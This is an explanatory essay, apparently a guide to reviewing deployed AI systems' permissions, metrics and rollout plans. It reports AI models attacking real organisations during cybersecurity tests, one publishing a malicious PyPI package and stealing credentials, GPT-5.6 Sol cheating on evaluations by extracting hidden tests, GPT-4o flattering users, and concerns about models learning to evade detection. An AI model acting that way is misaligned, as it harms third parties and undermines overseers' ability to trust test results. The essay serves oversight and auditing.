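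Now suppose the company lets the assistant send email without approval. The assistant still has 12 integrations and 132 pairs, and its test scores are unchanged because the model is the same. However, it can now email personnel records to a stranger, where before it could only put them in a draft. An outsider could email a request for a record and receive it in reply, without any employee seeing either message. Data can now leave the company through all 20 pairs at the top of the list. The worst result of an action without approval is now the theft of customer, personnel or financial data, which nobody can reverse, where before it was an embarrassing post or a lost folder.

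The company could let the assistant write only to colleagues, but then the assistant couldn't answer customers. Alternatively, the company could block messages to outsiders only when the assistant has opened one of the three sensitive sources during the same task, which would probably preserve most of the benefit. The reviewer would also have to check the assistant's memory, because an assistant that remembers earlier tasks might repeat a salary it read last week.

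### Test environments that were connected to real companies

In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Irregular, an outside company that evaluates AI models, had built the test environments. Someone had left the internet connection open, so the models did not have to escape. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had exploited a previously unknown flaw to get out of their test environment before they attacked Hugging Face.

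Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a fault in exercises where models had to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic stated in the prompt that everything was a simulation and that there was no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In one exercise, the made-up target also shared its name with a real website. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its engineers typically check that an invented name does not match an existing company or website, but this match went undetected.

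Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, and found and attacked the real one in four runs. It obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. A different Anthropic model, used only for internal research, failed to reach its fictional target, then scanned about 9,000 others and broke into another company's application.

Mythos 5, working much as a coding agent does, wrote a malicious software package and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One was a scanner at a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. Anthropic believes the scanner treated packages from the registry as safe to install. The model used the scanner to collect the company's credentials, then used those credentials to get further into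 the company's systems. The scanner had all three parts of a dangerous path: it took in packages published by strangers, had live credentials within reach and could connect to the outside.

Blocking the test machines' outgoing connections would have prevented all three incidents. Checking company names more carefully would not have prevented the Mythos 5 attack, which depended on a package name that nobody had yet registered. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody had carefully checked the internet paths before the tests began, and that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

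Reading a few transcripts would probably have missed the attacks. Anthropic found them in six of 141,006 runs, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including at least one. The victims didn't help discover the fault either, since neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion. Trying to open an outside web page from the test machine would have revealed the fault in minutes, which is a good reason to check permissions directly rather than infer them from a model's behaviour.

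The same supplier's mistakes affected the other two developers. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta learned of its case from Irregular, which called it the "exact same" problem that Anthropic had disclosed. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google's model entered three companies' systems in May, after guessing a password in one run and finding exposed credentials in two others. According to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, Google learned of this from Irregular in late July but confirmed it only in September, after a newspaper asked about it. Google said that nobody had suffered any damage.

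Irregular argued that the published cases were "not materially separate incidents", because they came from a single evaluation scenario. A critic quoted by The Record replied, "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident." Anthropic's account describes three different scenarios, which supports the critic. An inventory limited to a developer's own systems would have missed the fault however the incidents are counted.

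A source told Gold that some test environments have limited internet access on purpose, to imitate real attacks. Cutting off every test from the internet therefore isn't a complete solution, and the reviewer has to check the limits of each environment separately. Anthropic had also run the tests without the safeguards in its released products, which it says would have blocked the attacks. When a test runs without those safeguards, the environment has to provide the containment.

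In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. In September, it also blamed the models' biased reasoning and recklessness, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. Both explanations are plausible, because the models reacted differently to the same open connection. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then reasoned that it was not. The research model stopped when it realised its target was real, and Google says that Gemini did too. But these two models stopped only after they had broken in, so a company should not rely on a model's judgement instead of closing the connection.

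A reviewer should check what a system can do while it runs, and also that it can stop and hand the problem to a person, which an inventory could easily leave out. In the January 2026 incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its own target, which made the task impossible. SC Media reported that the model tried eight times to abandon the task, could not, and looked for other ways to finish. It then attacked a real organisation's machine.

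### A hospital model outside the developer's own tests

Medicine provides older evidence that a model's results depend on what surrounds it. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better when treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis from their record. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model was a fairly simple statistical one and could only raise an alert, so the comparison with an AI agent is limited.

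In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the model's scores with what had happened in 38,455 past hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7 per cent of the stays. The researchers measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The model's AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reports that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often gave false alarms.

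Epic disputed the study. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical use. Later studies suggest that the model's performance also depended on the hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for the same model across several validations, from slightly worse than guessing to rather good.

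One likely cause was the original model's use of antibiotics as a predictor, which Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) mention in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model's warnings may partly have repeated the doctor's own suspicion. A reviewer who listed the model's inputs and when each one arrived might have spotted this before any hospital switched the model on.

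Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. The new version did better at every site. This time, the results were broadly consistent with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86.

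The hospitals still needed very different alert thresholds. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. The model also cannot give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count. This affected 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan but only about 10 per cent at Emory. The researchers point out that hospitals differ in how consistently they can run the blood test in time, which depends on staffing and laboratories rather than on the model.

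Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version before their hospitals decided whether to use it. The model ran on live data and scored every adult patient every 15 minutes, but clinicians never saw the scores. Across 198,494 encounters, the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition of sepsis. Under the definition used in training, it was 0.89 overall but 0.75 when the researchers counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a lactic acid test, which is often an early sign that the doctor suspects sepsis. The model was therefore less useful as an early warning than one would expect from the overall AUC.

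A company could test an office assistant in a similar way, by letting it read live data but recording its emails instead of sending them. The company would see which emails would have leaked information, but not how people would have replied or what the assistant would have done next. Hospitals have had good reason to run such tests for years, yet Wong, Currey and colleagues report that more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original sepsis model in August 2025.

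### If there are too many combinations to test

The office assistant has 12 integrations that can each be switched on or off, which gives 4,096 possible versions before anyone changes a permission or a filter. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results reveal much beyond the settings tested. On this view, reviewing the assembled system is hopeless, and reviewers might as well concentrate on the model.

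This objection usually isn't decisive, because the reviewer doesn't have to predict the model's behaviour in every combination. Limits on permissions apply whatever the model does. If the assistant cannot send email to outsiders, none of the 20 most worrying pairs can be used to send data out, and the reviewer only has to verify that the block works. Removing a permission that nobody needs also takes much less work than testing it.

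Some permissions are too useful to remove. For payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, the company can require a person to approve each action. The approver should see exactly what the system is about to do and which source prompted it. But people pay less attention when almost every request is harmless. For the sepsis model, Wong, Currey and colleagues calculated that staff would have to handle or silence about 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that develops within the next 12 hours. Attacks would presumably make up a much smaller share of an office assistant's requests. The company should therefore ask for approval rarely, and only where a mistake would do serious harm.

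Re-review triggers cover changes made after launch. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to require another review, and Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against overreacting to small ones. A full review after every update would be impractical for a company that updates its system each week. With the inventory, the reviewer can recheck only the paths that a change affects. For example, adding permission to send email affects the 11 pairs that end in the mailbox and any longer path that passes through them. A new model could behave differently on every path, so it needs a wider review.

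These measures leave several risks uncovered. Limits on permissions will not stop an assistant that is allowed to edit files from putting a wrong figure in a budget. Limits can also fail because someone set them wrongly, as happened in Irregular's test environments, where the developers believed a restriction existed and did not check. Triggers depend on someone recognising a change, but a system's behaviour can shift gradually, and outsiders can change things without telling the company, such as when someone registers a previously unclaimed domain name. The company therefore also needs to monitor the live system and give someone the authority to withdraw a permission immediately when the logs show the assistant doing something the review did not foresee.

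## What should a review of target metrics check?

A review of target metrics should check what each metric stands for, how it could rise without any real improvement, and what result would stop a launch. Companies use these metrics at three points, and a flawed metric causes different problems at each.

During training, the model writes answers, and people or software score them. The scores act as rewards, making high-scoring answers more likely, so a flaw in the scoring changes how the model behaves.

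Before a launch, the company uses metrics to help it choose between finished versions. In an A/B test, it gives a new version to a small share of users, leaves the others with the old one, and compares how highly the two groups rate their version, how often they come back or how long they stay. A flaw in these metrics can lead the company to launch the wrong version.

Companies and outside evaluators also publish numbers as evidence of safety, such as how often a system gives harmful answers. A flaw in one of these numbers misleads readers but doesn't change the system. Such a number becomes a target metric only when the company trains the system to improve it or makes a launch depend on it.

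The reviewer should find out where the company uses each metric. If the same metric is used in both a training reward and a launch test, the test is a poor check on the reward, because training has already pushed the model to do well on that metric.

### Why a better score can mean a worse system

Nobody can directly measure how much good a chatbot does its users, so companies use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for that benefit. Proxies tend to become less reliable once people start trying to raise them, a problem often called Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart.

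Suppose a version's score P is the sum of its true value to users, V, and an error, E, which covers everything else that affects the score. V and E are independent, and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero, so zero represents an average version. If a version scores p, its expected true value is

p × var(V) / (var(V) + var(E))

Here "var" means variance, a measure of how much something varies across versions. If both variances are 1, the expected true value is half the score.

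Now suppose a company builds 20 versions and launches the one with the highest score. On average, that version scores about 2.64, but its true value is about 1.32, half its score. Choosing by the proxy is still much better than choosing at random, but if the company could measure true value directly, it could launch a version worth about 1.87 on average.

The result is worse if the error varies more. With var(E) at 4, the winner scores about 4.18 but is worth only about 0.84, so the company has a worse product despite the higher score. This could easily happen in training, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, and it may be easier to make an answer sound confident than to make it correct.

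The errors described so far, such as a user pressing the wrong button, are harmless, but flattery raises the score and can also hurt the user. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy, a model's tendency to seek approval at the expense of everything else, as exploiting quirks in the people who judge the answers instead of improving the answers.

To include this harm, suppose each unit of error reduces the user's benefit by k units, so that a version is worth V − kE. With both variances at 1, a version that scores p has an expected worth of p × (1 − k) / 2. If k is 0.5, the best-scoring of 20 versions is worth about 0.66. If k is 1, it is worth no more than an average version. If k is 2, it is worth about −1.32, so the company would do better to choose at random. Trying more versions then lowers the expected worth further, to about −1.77 for the best-scoring of 100.

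A bigger A/B test doesn't solve this problem. More users average out random mistakes, but flattery will still raise the average rating if most people enjoy it. In practice nobody knows k or the two variances precisely, but the reviewer can still ask what besides real benefit raises the score, and whether any of it does harm.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

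OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several reward signals. They cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's published rules for model behaviour), and whether users like it. The balance between these signals shapes how the model behaves. For each update, engineers often test many small changes separately and then combine them in one model.

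The April changes concerned user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and did not say how much weight each signal had, so outsiders cannot verify the explanation.

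The update then went through OpenAI's usual review. Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions, covered areas such as maths, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered malicious users, but flattery can harm people who have no bad intentions. OpenAI also tested for deception and invented facts, but more to track progress than to decide on launches. No launch test specifically tracked sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time.

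The small group of users who tried the new version in the A/B test seemed to like it. These tests normally measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The launch test therefore partly measured what the new reward signal had trained the model to get.

The doubts came from experienced staff, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model before launch, a check they call a "vibe check". Some said this one felt slightly off, and some were worried about its changed tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back an update with good figures. It launched the update because users had responded well, and a week later it said this was the wrong call.

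OpenAI monitored the new version over the weekend and by Sunday had decided to act. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In a longer account three days later, it promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as grounds for stopping a launch, even when A/B results were good and the only contrary evidence was people's judgement. It planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

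Experts told Fortune (2025) that targeted changes might help a little with sycophancy, but that dealing with it fully would require developers to change how they build and train models.

### What later reporting adds

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions of ChatGPT and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. A version known internally as HH then did best in an A/B test. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The rate at which users returned had become an important measure for the product team, but OpenAI's own account mentions only "usage patterns".

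The two accounts also differ on the testers' warning. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Three employees told the newspaper that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created an internal Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both accounts could be accurate if the testers' formal notes did not mention sycophancy. Whoever approved the launch could have learned of the concern by asking that team.

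The rollback fixed less than it seemed to. OpenAI restored a late-March version, known as GG, and described its answers as more balanced. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. A company that relies on rollback as a safeguard should therefore test the version it plans to restore.

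The evidence about the models that followed is better. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and Common Sense Media, a nonprofit, found that it detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o but could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI, however, said it had made its safeguards more reliable in such conversations. The improvement seems real, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI has ever stopped a launch because its testers disliked a version that users preferred.

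The pressure behind the original mistake also continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set several goals, including a 5 per cent increase in daily active users by the end of the year. A company can pursue such a goal honestly by making its product more useful, but the goal also gives an outsider reason to ask how staff are trying to meet it.

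### Is it good for users if they like it?

OpenAI has a serious answer to such criticism. Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company looks at whether users return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. People usually know what they need better than a reviewer does, and they tend to stop using tools that waste their time. Even a safe system does little good if nobody wants to use it.

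The April episode provides some evidence for this view, since users noticed the flattery straight away and complained loudly. But they complained after the launch, whereas the favourable ratings came from the A/B test. People can like one flattering answer and still dislike a chatbot that flatters them all day, so a company's results depend on when it asks users and what it asks them about.

The reply is strongest where users soon find out whether an answer was good, as when a programmer runs code that the model wrote. Someone who asks whether to stop a treatment or invest in a friend's business may not learn for months, if ever, whether the advice was sound, so a thumbs-up given in the first minute mostly records how the answer felt. In the formula, the error varies much more for such questions, so the rating should get less weight.

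A company can test whether users' preferences are evidence of benefit. It could take questions with known answers, write one correct but unwelcome reply and one pleasant but wrong reply to each, and ask users which they prefer. It could then tell them which reply is correct and ask again. If users mostly choose the correct replies from the start, their preferences are decent evidence of benefit, at least for questions of that kind. If many change their minds, the company should not let first impressions decide a launch.

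The rate at which users return needs its own test. OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely or unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often, so this does not show that heavy use caused the harm. But a retention figure counts these people as successes whether the chatbot is harming them or merely failing to help.

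Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that nearly 50 people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and that three of them died. These cases cannot show how often such crises happen or what would have happened without the chatbot. OpenAI's analysis after the release of GPT-5 found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 per cent of users, which would be about 560,000 people. A system's average rating could rise while people in that group got worse, so its general popularity is not evidence that it is good for them.

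### When health costs stood in for health needs

An older case from American medicine shows that a proxy can fail without anyone manipulating it. Health systems run programmes that give extra help, such as dedicated nurses, to patients with complex needs. To find these patients, many health systems bought software that predicted the cost of each patient's care over the following year. This seemed reasonable because sicker patients cost more on average.

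*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) tested one of the most widely used risk-scoring algorithms on a large academic hospital's records from 2013 to 2015. It compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their risk score was in the top 3 per cent, and asked doctors to consider the others in the top 45 per cent. The algorithm did not use race as an input.

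The software was good at predicting costs, the task its makers had set. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. Checking the predictions against actual costs would therefore have revealed little sign of bias.

The researchers then compared the scores with patients' illnesses. At the score where automatic selection began, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3 per cent more than the 3.8 among White patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney failure at the same score. The gap arose because Black patients' care cost an average of $1,801 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The lower spending was probably due to poverty, practical barriers to getting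 care, and differences in how doctors treated Black patients.

In the formula's terms, the error depended on the patient and systematically lowered the scores of one group. The bias would therefore have remained even with more data or a more accurate prediction of costs. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that if patients with the same score had been equally ill, Black patients would have made up 46.5 per cent of those selected automatically, instead of 17.7 per cent.

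They also trained three new models on the same data to see how much the choice of target mattered. Among the 3 per cent of patients with the highest scores, 14.1 per cent were Black when the model predicted total cost, 21.0 per cent when it predicted avoidable cost, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted chronic conditions. A hospital would have lost fairly little accuracy by changing the target. The patients selected by predicted chronic conditions accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs, compared with 16.5 per cent for those selected by predicted cost.

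Human judgement corrected only a small part of the problem. Doctors made the final decision for many patients, and 19.2 per cent of those who entered the programme were Black, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random. If a company answers concerns about a metric by pointing to the people who review its results, it should show how often those people change the outcome.

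The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers to test a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced this measure of bias by 84 per cent. Because only the target changed, this is unusually clear evidence that the original target was at fault.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a measure, and the model would have been approved. Comparing possible targets can take little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that, in the paper's own test on this case, identified the least biased target using 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of the available data.

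### One set of tests, three safety figures

Safety figures that outsiders publish also depend on choices. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. A model with a long horizon can do more without help, so the figure helps in judging whether it could, for example, automate AI research. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

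Sol often cheated. In some tasks, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. It calculated the horizon in three ways.

| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
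|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

The lowest figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, as Transformer notes, and the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The interval in the second row is very wide because METR had no data for several of its most informative long tasks after it excluded the cheating attempts.

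Suppose a company had promised extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 40 hours, or one working week. Sol would fall below the limit under METR's standard rule and above it under the other two. A company that could pick the rule after seeing the results could therefore decide whether its promise applied.

The right rule for scoring cheating depends on the purpose. A customer who wants honest work should count cheating as failure. For someone assessing danger, that rule gives the most reassuring of the three figures, even though a model that can extract hidden source code has shown a worrying ability. The cheating rate can also depend on how testers word the tasks and instructions.

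METR published all three figures but did not treat any of them as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. This was a sensible way to handle the problem, although a reader who saw only "11.3 hours" in a summary would not have known about METR's reservations.

METR also gave a reason to be wary when scores improve. It found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. It approved of OpenAI's decision not to train against Sol's chain of thought, because such training would encourage the model to hide its intentions.

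This matters for the later test in which Sol often attacked a planted target and GPT-6 Astra never did. An auditor would want to know whether Astra's training had included similar tests. If it had, the result would be weaker evidence about how Astra behaves in situations it was not trained on.

### What a reviewer should require

For every target metric, the company should write down what the number is for and why raising it should help. The hospital software would have needed a sentence such as "patients who will cost more need more care", which a doctor could have challenged before anyone trained a model. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* already includes a similar question about whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. The company should also write down how it combines its metrics, since the problem with GPT-4o probably came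 from the balance between several reward signals.

For each target metric, the company should also watch a counter-metric, a number that would reveal harm while the target is rising. The table lists some possible counter-metrics.

| Target metric | What it should stand for | How it could rise anyway | Possible counter-metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up ratings | Helpful answers | Flattery | How often the model endorses a user's false claim |
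| Daily return | Lasting usefulness | Dependence on the chatbot | Users' well-being several weeks later |
| Accuracy in predicting costs | Finding patients who need care | Better prediction of who gets treatment | Illness at the same score, by group |
| Score on a health test | Good medical advice | Longer answers | Score for answers of equal length |
| A low rate of detected cheating | Honest behaviour | Better concealment | Results on new tests unknown to the training team |

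The company should set limits for the counter-metrics before it sees any results. For example, it could decide not to launch a version that endorses false claims more often than the current one, whatever its ratings. Without a limit, staff who want to launch can explain away a bad result. In April 2025, the company already had a warning and judged that the good figures outweighed it, so a sycophancy score with no limit might have changed nothing.

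Adding counter-metrics increases the chance of a false alarm. If a company watches 20 independent ones, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm at each launch, about 64 per cent of launches will set off at least one. Staff would soon get used to ignoring the alarms, so it is better to let a few important measures block a launch and treat the rest as reasons to look more closely.

Results should be reported for separate groups as well as on average. In the hospital study, a comparison by race revealed the problem. For a chatbot, the relevant groups would include the heaviest users, teenagers, and people who show signs of distress. Some of these groups are small, so the company will need enough users in each to detect rare harms. Identifying people in distress involves sensitive data, so an auditor may have to work with totals instead of individual conversations.

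The company should also observe users for long enough to detect effects that develop slowly. The flattery in HH became obvious within days, so a short test could have caught it if anyone had measured it. Dependence can take weeks or months to develop. A company can't reasonably delay every small update that long, but it could keep some volunteers on the old version after a launch and later compare them with users of the new one. It would then need to be willing to withdraw an update that had already become popular.

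A company will sometimes launch a system despite a tester's warning, and sometimes rightly, because testers can be wrong. It should record who objected, what evidence they had, who overruled them and why. A later reviewer can then check whether rejected warnings proved correct more often than managers expected. An auditor with access to launch records could also count how many times OpenAI has used its promised power to stop a launch because of a model's behaviour.

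Finally, auditors should be able to choose some of the measures themselves. Brundage and colleagues recommend this, and they want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming. The risks they think an audit should cover include addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm, which a company's own launch metrics may leave out. To be fair to the developer, the auditor can announce what it will measure and what result it considers acceptable, while keeping the test questions secret and replacing them regularly.

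The hospital study is a good argument for giving auditors this freedom. The researchers had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished, and they chose to measure illness even though the software predicted cost. An auditor limited to checking the manufacturer's claims about cost would have found them accurate. The researchers also had the software's inputs, its scores and the definition of its target, which outsiders rarely get.

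## What should a review of the rollout plan check?

A review of the rollout plan should check whether each stage is large and long enough to reveal the harms the company is worried about, and what the company will do if it finds one. Even a well-chosen metric is of little use if someone checks it before enough people have used the system.

### Forms of staged release

Companies combine the forms in this table and do not always follow this order.

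| Form | How it works | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unseen | The new system proposes actions on live cases, but the existing process decides | Where the two disagree in ordinary work | How people would respond, and what would happen next |
| Small random share | A few per cent of users, picked at random, get the new system | How often common problems occur | Most rare or slow harm, and attackers outside the group |
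| Vetted users | The company admits people it has checked | What skilled people can achieve with the system | What strangers with bad intentions would try |
| Limited permissions | Many people use the system, but it needs approval for risky actions | Which risky actions it asks to take | How it behaves when nobody has to approve |
| General release | Anyone may use the system, or anyone who pays | Rare harm, misuse and the effects of long use | Harm early enough to spare the first victims |

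*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, illustrates running a system unseen with software that manages a telecoms network. The existing controller stays in charge while the new software proposes actions, and engineers estimate how each proposed action would have performed compared with the real one. They continue until the difference is stable across conditions such as changing traffic and broken links. The estimate can be wrong because nobody sees what the proposed action would have led to. The hospitals that ran the second sepsis model unseen had an easier task, since a prediction that staff don't see does not change which patients fall ill.

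A company can also test a new model by replaying past tasks. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol each produce the next turn in 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. Another model simulated the tools' responses. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's turns (0.063 per cent) and 73 of Sol's (0.135 per cent). But it flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

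The replay was fairly realistic. When a judge model was asked to pick the real run from a pair, it wrongly chose Astra's simulated run 42.6 per cent of the time. A judge that could not tell them apart would be wrong 50 per cent of the time. But Astra mentioned the possibility of a test in its reasoning in 9.6 per cent of runs, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original traffic. OpenAI also cautions that the tasks of its staff differ from those of its customers.

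*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares forecasts from replay with what happened after release. Replay was more accurate than assuming the old rate would continue in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. Replay is therefore better at warning of large changes than at measuring small ones.

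Nubank, a Brazilian bank, screens its customer-service agents on simulated conversations. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that 100 test runs took less than ten minutes and the screening caught failed calls to other programs and a faulty server configuration. In these tests, tools that could change a customer's records returned made-up responses, so the screening could not reveal side effects or faults in the bank's own systems.

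Asking for approval does not prevent every failure either. OpenAI tested its models on deliberately confusing office tasks, with and without a policy that told them when to get the user's approval. The policy reduced the rate of unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised payments, from 18.8 to 8.0 per cent for Sol, but only from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent for Astra. The policy was an instruction to the model, not a limit that the software enforced.

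### Why clean tests cannot exclude rare harm

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of conversations, and that each conversation is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95 per cent upper bound. If the true rate were higher, testers would have had more than a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

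A system that completes 3,000 test conversations without a failure could still fail in 1 of every 1,000. At 10 million conversations a day, that could mean 10,000 failures a day. To lower this upper bound to one failure a day, testers would need 30 million conversations without a failure, which is three days of the service's entire traffic.

Astra's replay of 54,218 tasks produced no flags at the highest severity level, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. Such actions may never occur, but the replay cannot rule them out. The upper bound on their rate is about 1 in 18,000, which would mean roughly 550 cases a day at 10 million tasks a day.

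The bound also applies only to conditions like those of the test. In OpenAI's test, Astra never attacked the planted targets. The UK's AI Security Institute then simulated difficult hacking exercises in which someone appeared to have left the internet connected by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra took malicious actions, such as slipping harmful code into open-source software, in 60 of 499 runs. It still did so in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, so these results are uncertain evidence about the real world, but they are a good reason not to generalise from one test in which no attacks occurred.

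### How long should a stage last?

The same arithmetic gives the length of a stage. Suppose the company gives the new system 1 per cent of its traffic, or 100,000 conversations a day, and that the system causes a certain harm in 1 conversation in 100,000. The harm then occurs once a day on average. The chance that it occurs at least once in t days is 1 − e⁻ᵗ, which reaches 95 per cent after three days.

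Somebody also has to notice it. If the company notices only one case in five, it needs 15 days for a 95 per cent chance of noticing at least one. In general,

days needed = 3 / (daily conversations × share in the stage × harm rate × share of cases noticed)

Staff might dismiss a single report as a fluke. Waiting until they have probably noticed two cases takes about 24 days.

After a full release, the same harm would occur about 100 times a day, and the company would have a 95 per cent chance of noticing a case within four hours. By then about 15 cases would have occurred, the same number as in 15 days of the small stage. The harm done before the first warning is therefore about the same at either scale, but a small stage reduces the harm done between the warning and the withdrawal. If withdrawal takes a day, as restoring the earlier GPT-4o did, the company should expect one more case at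 1 per cent of traffic and 100 more after a full release.

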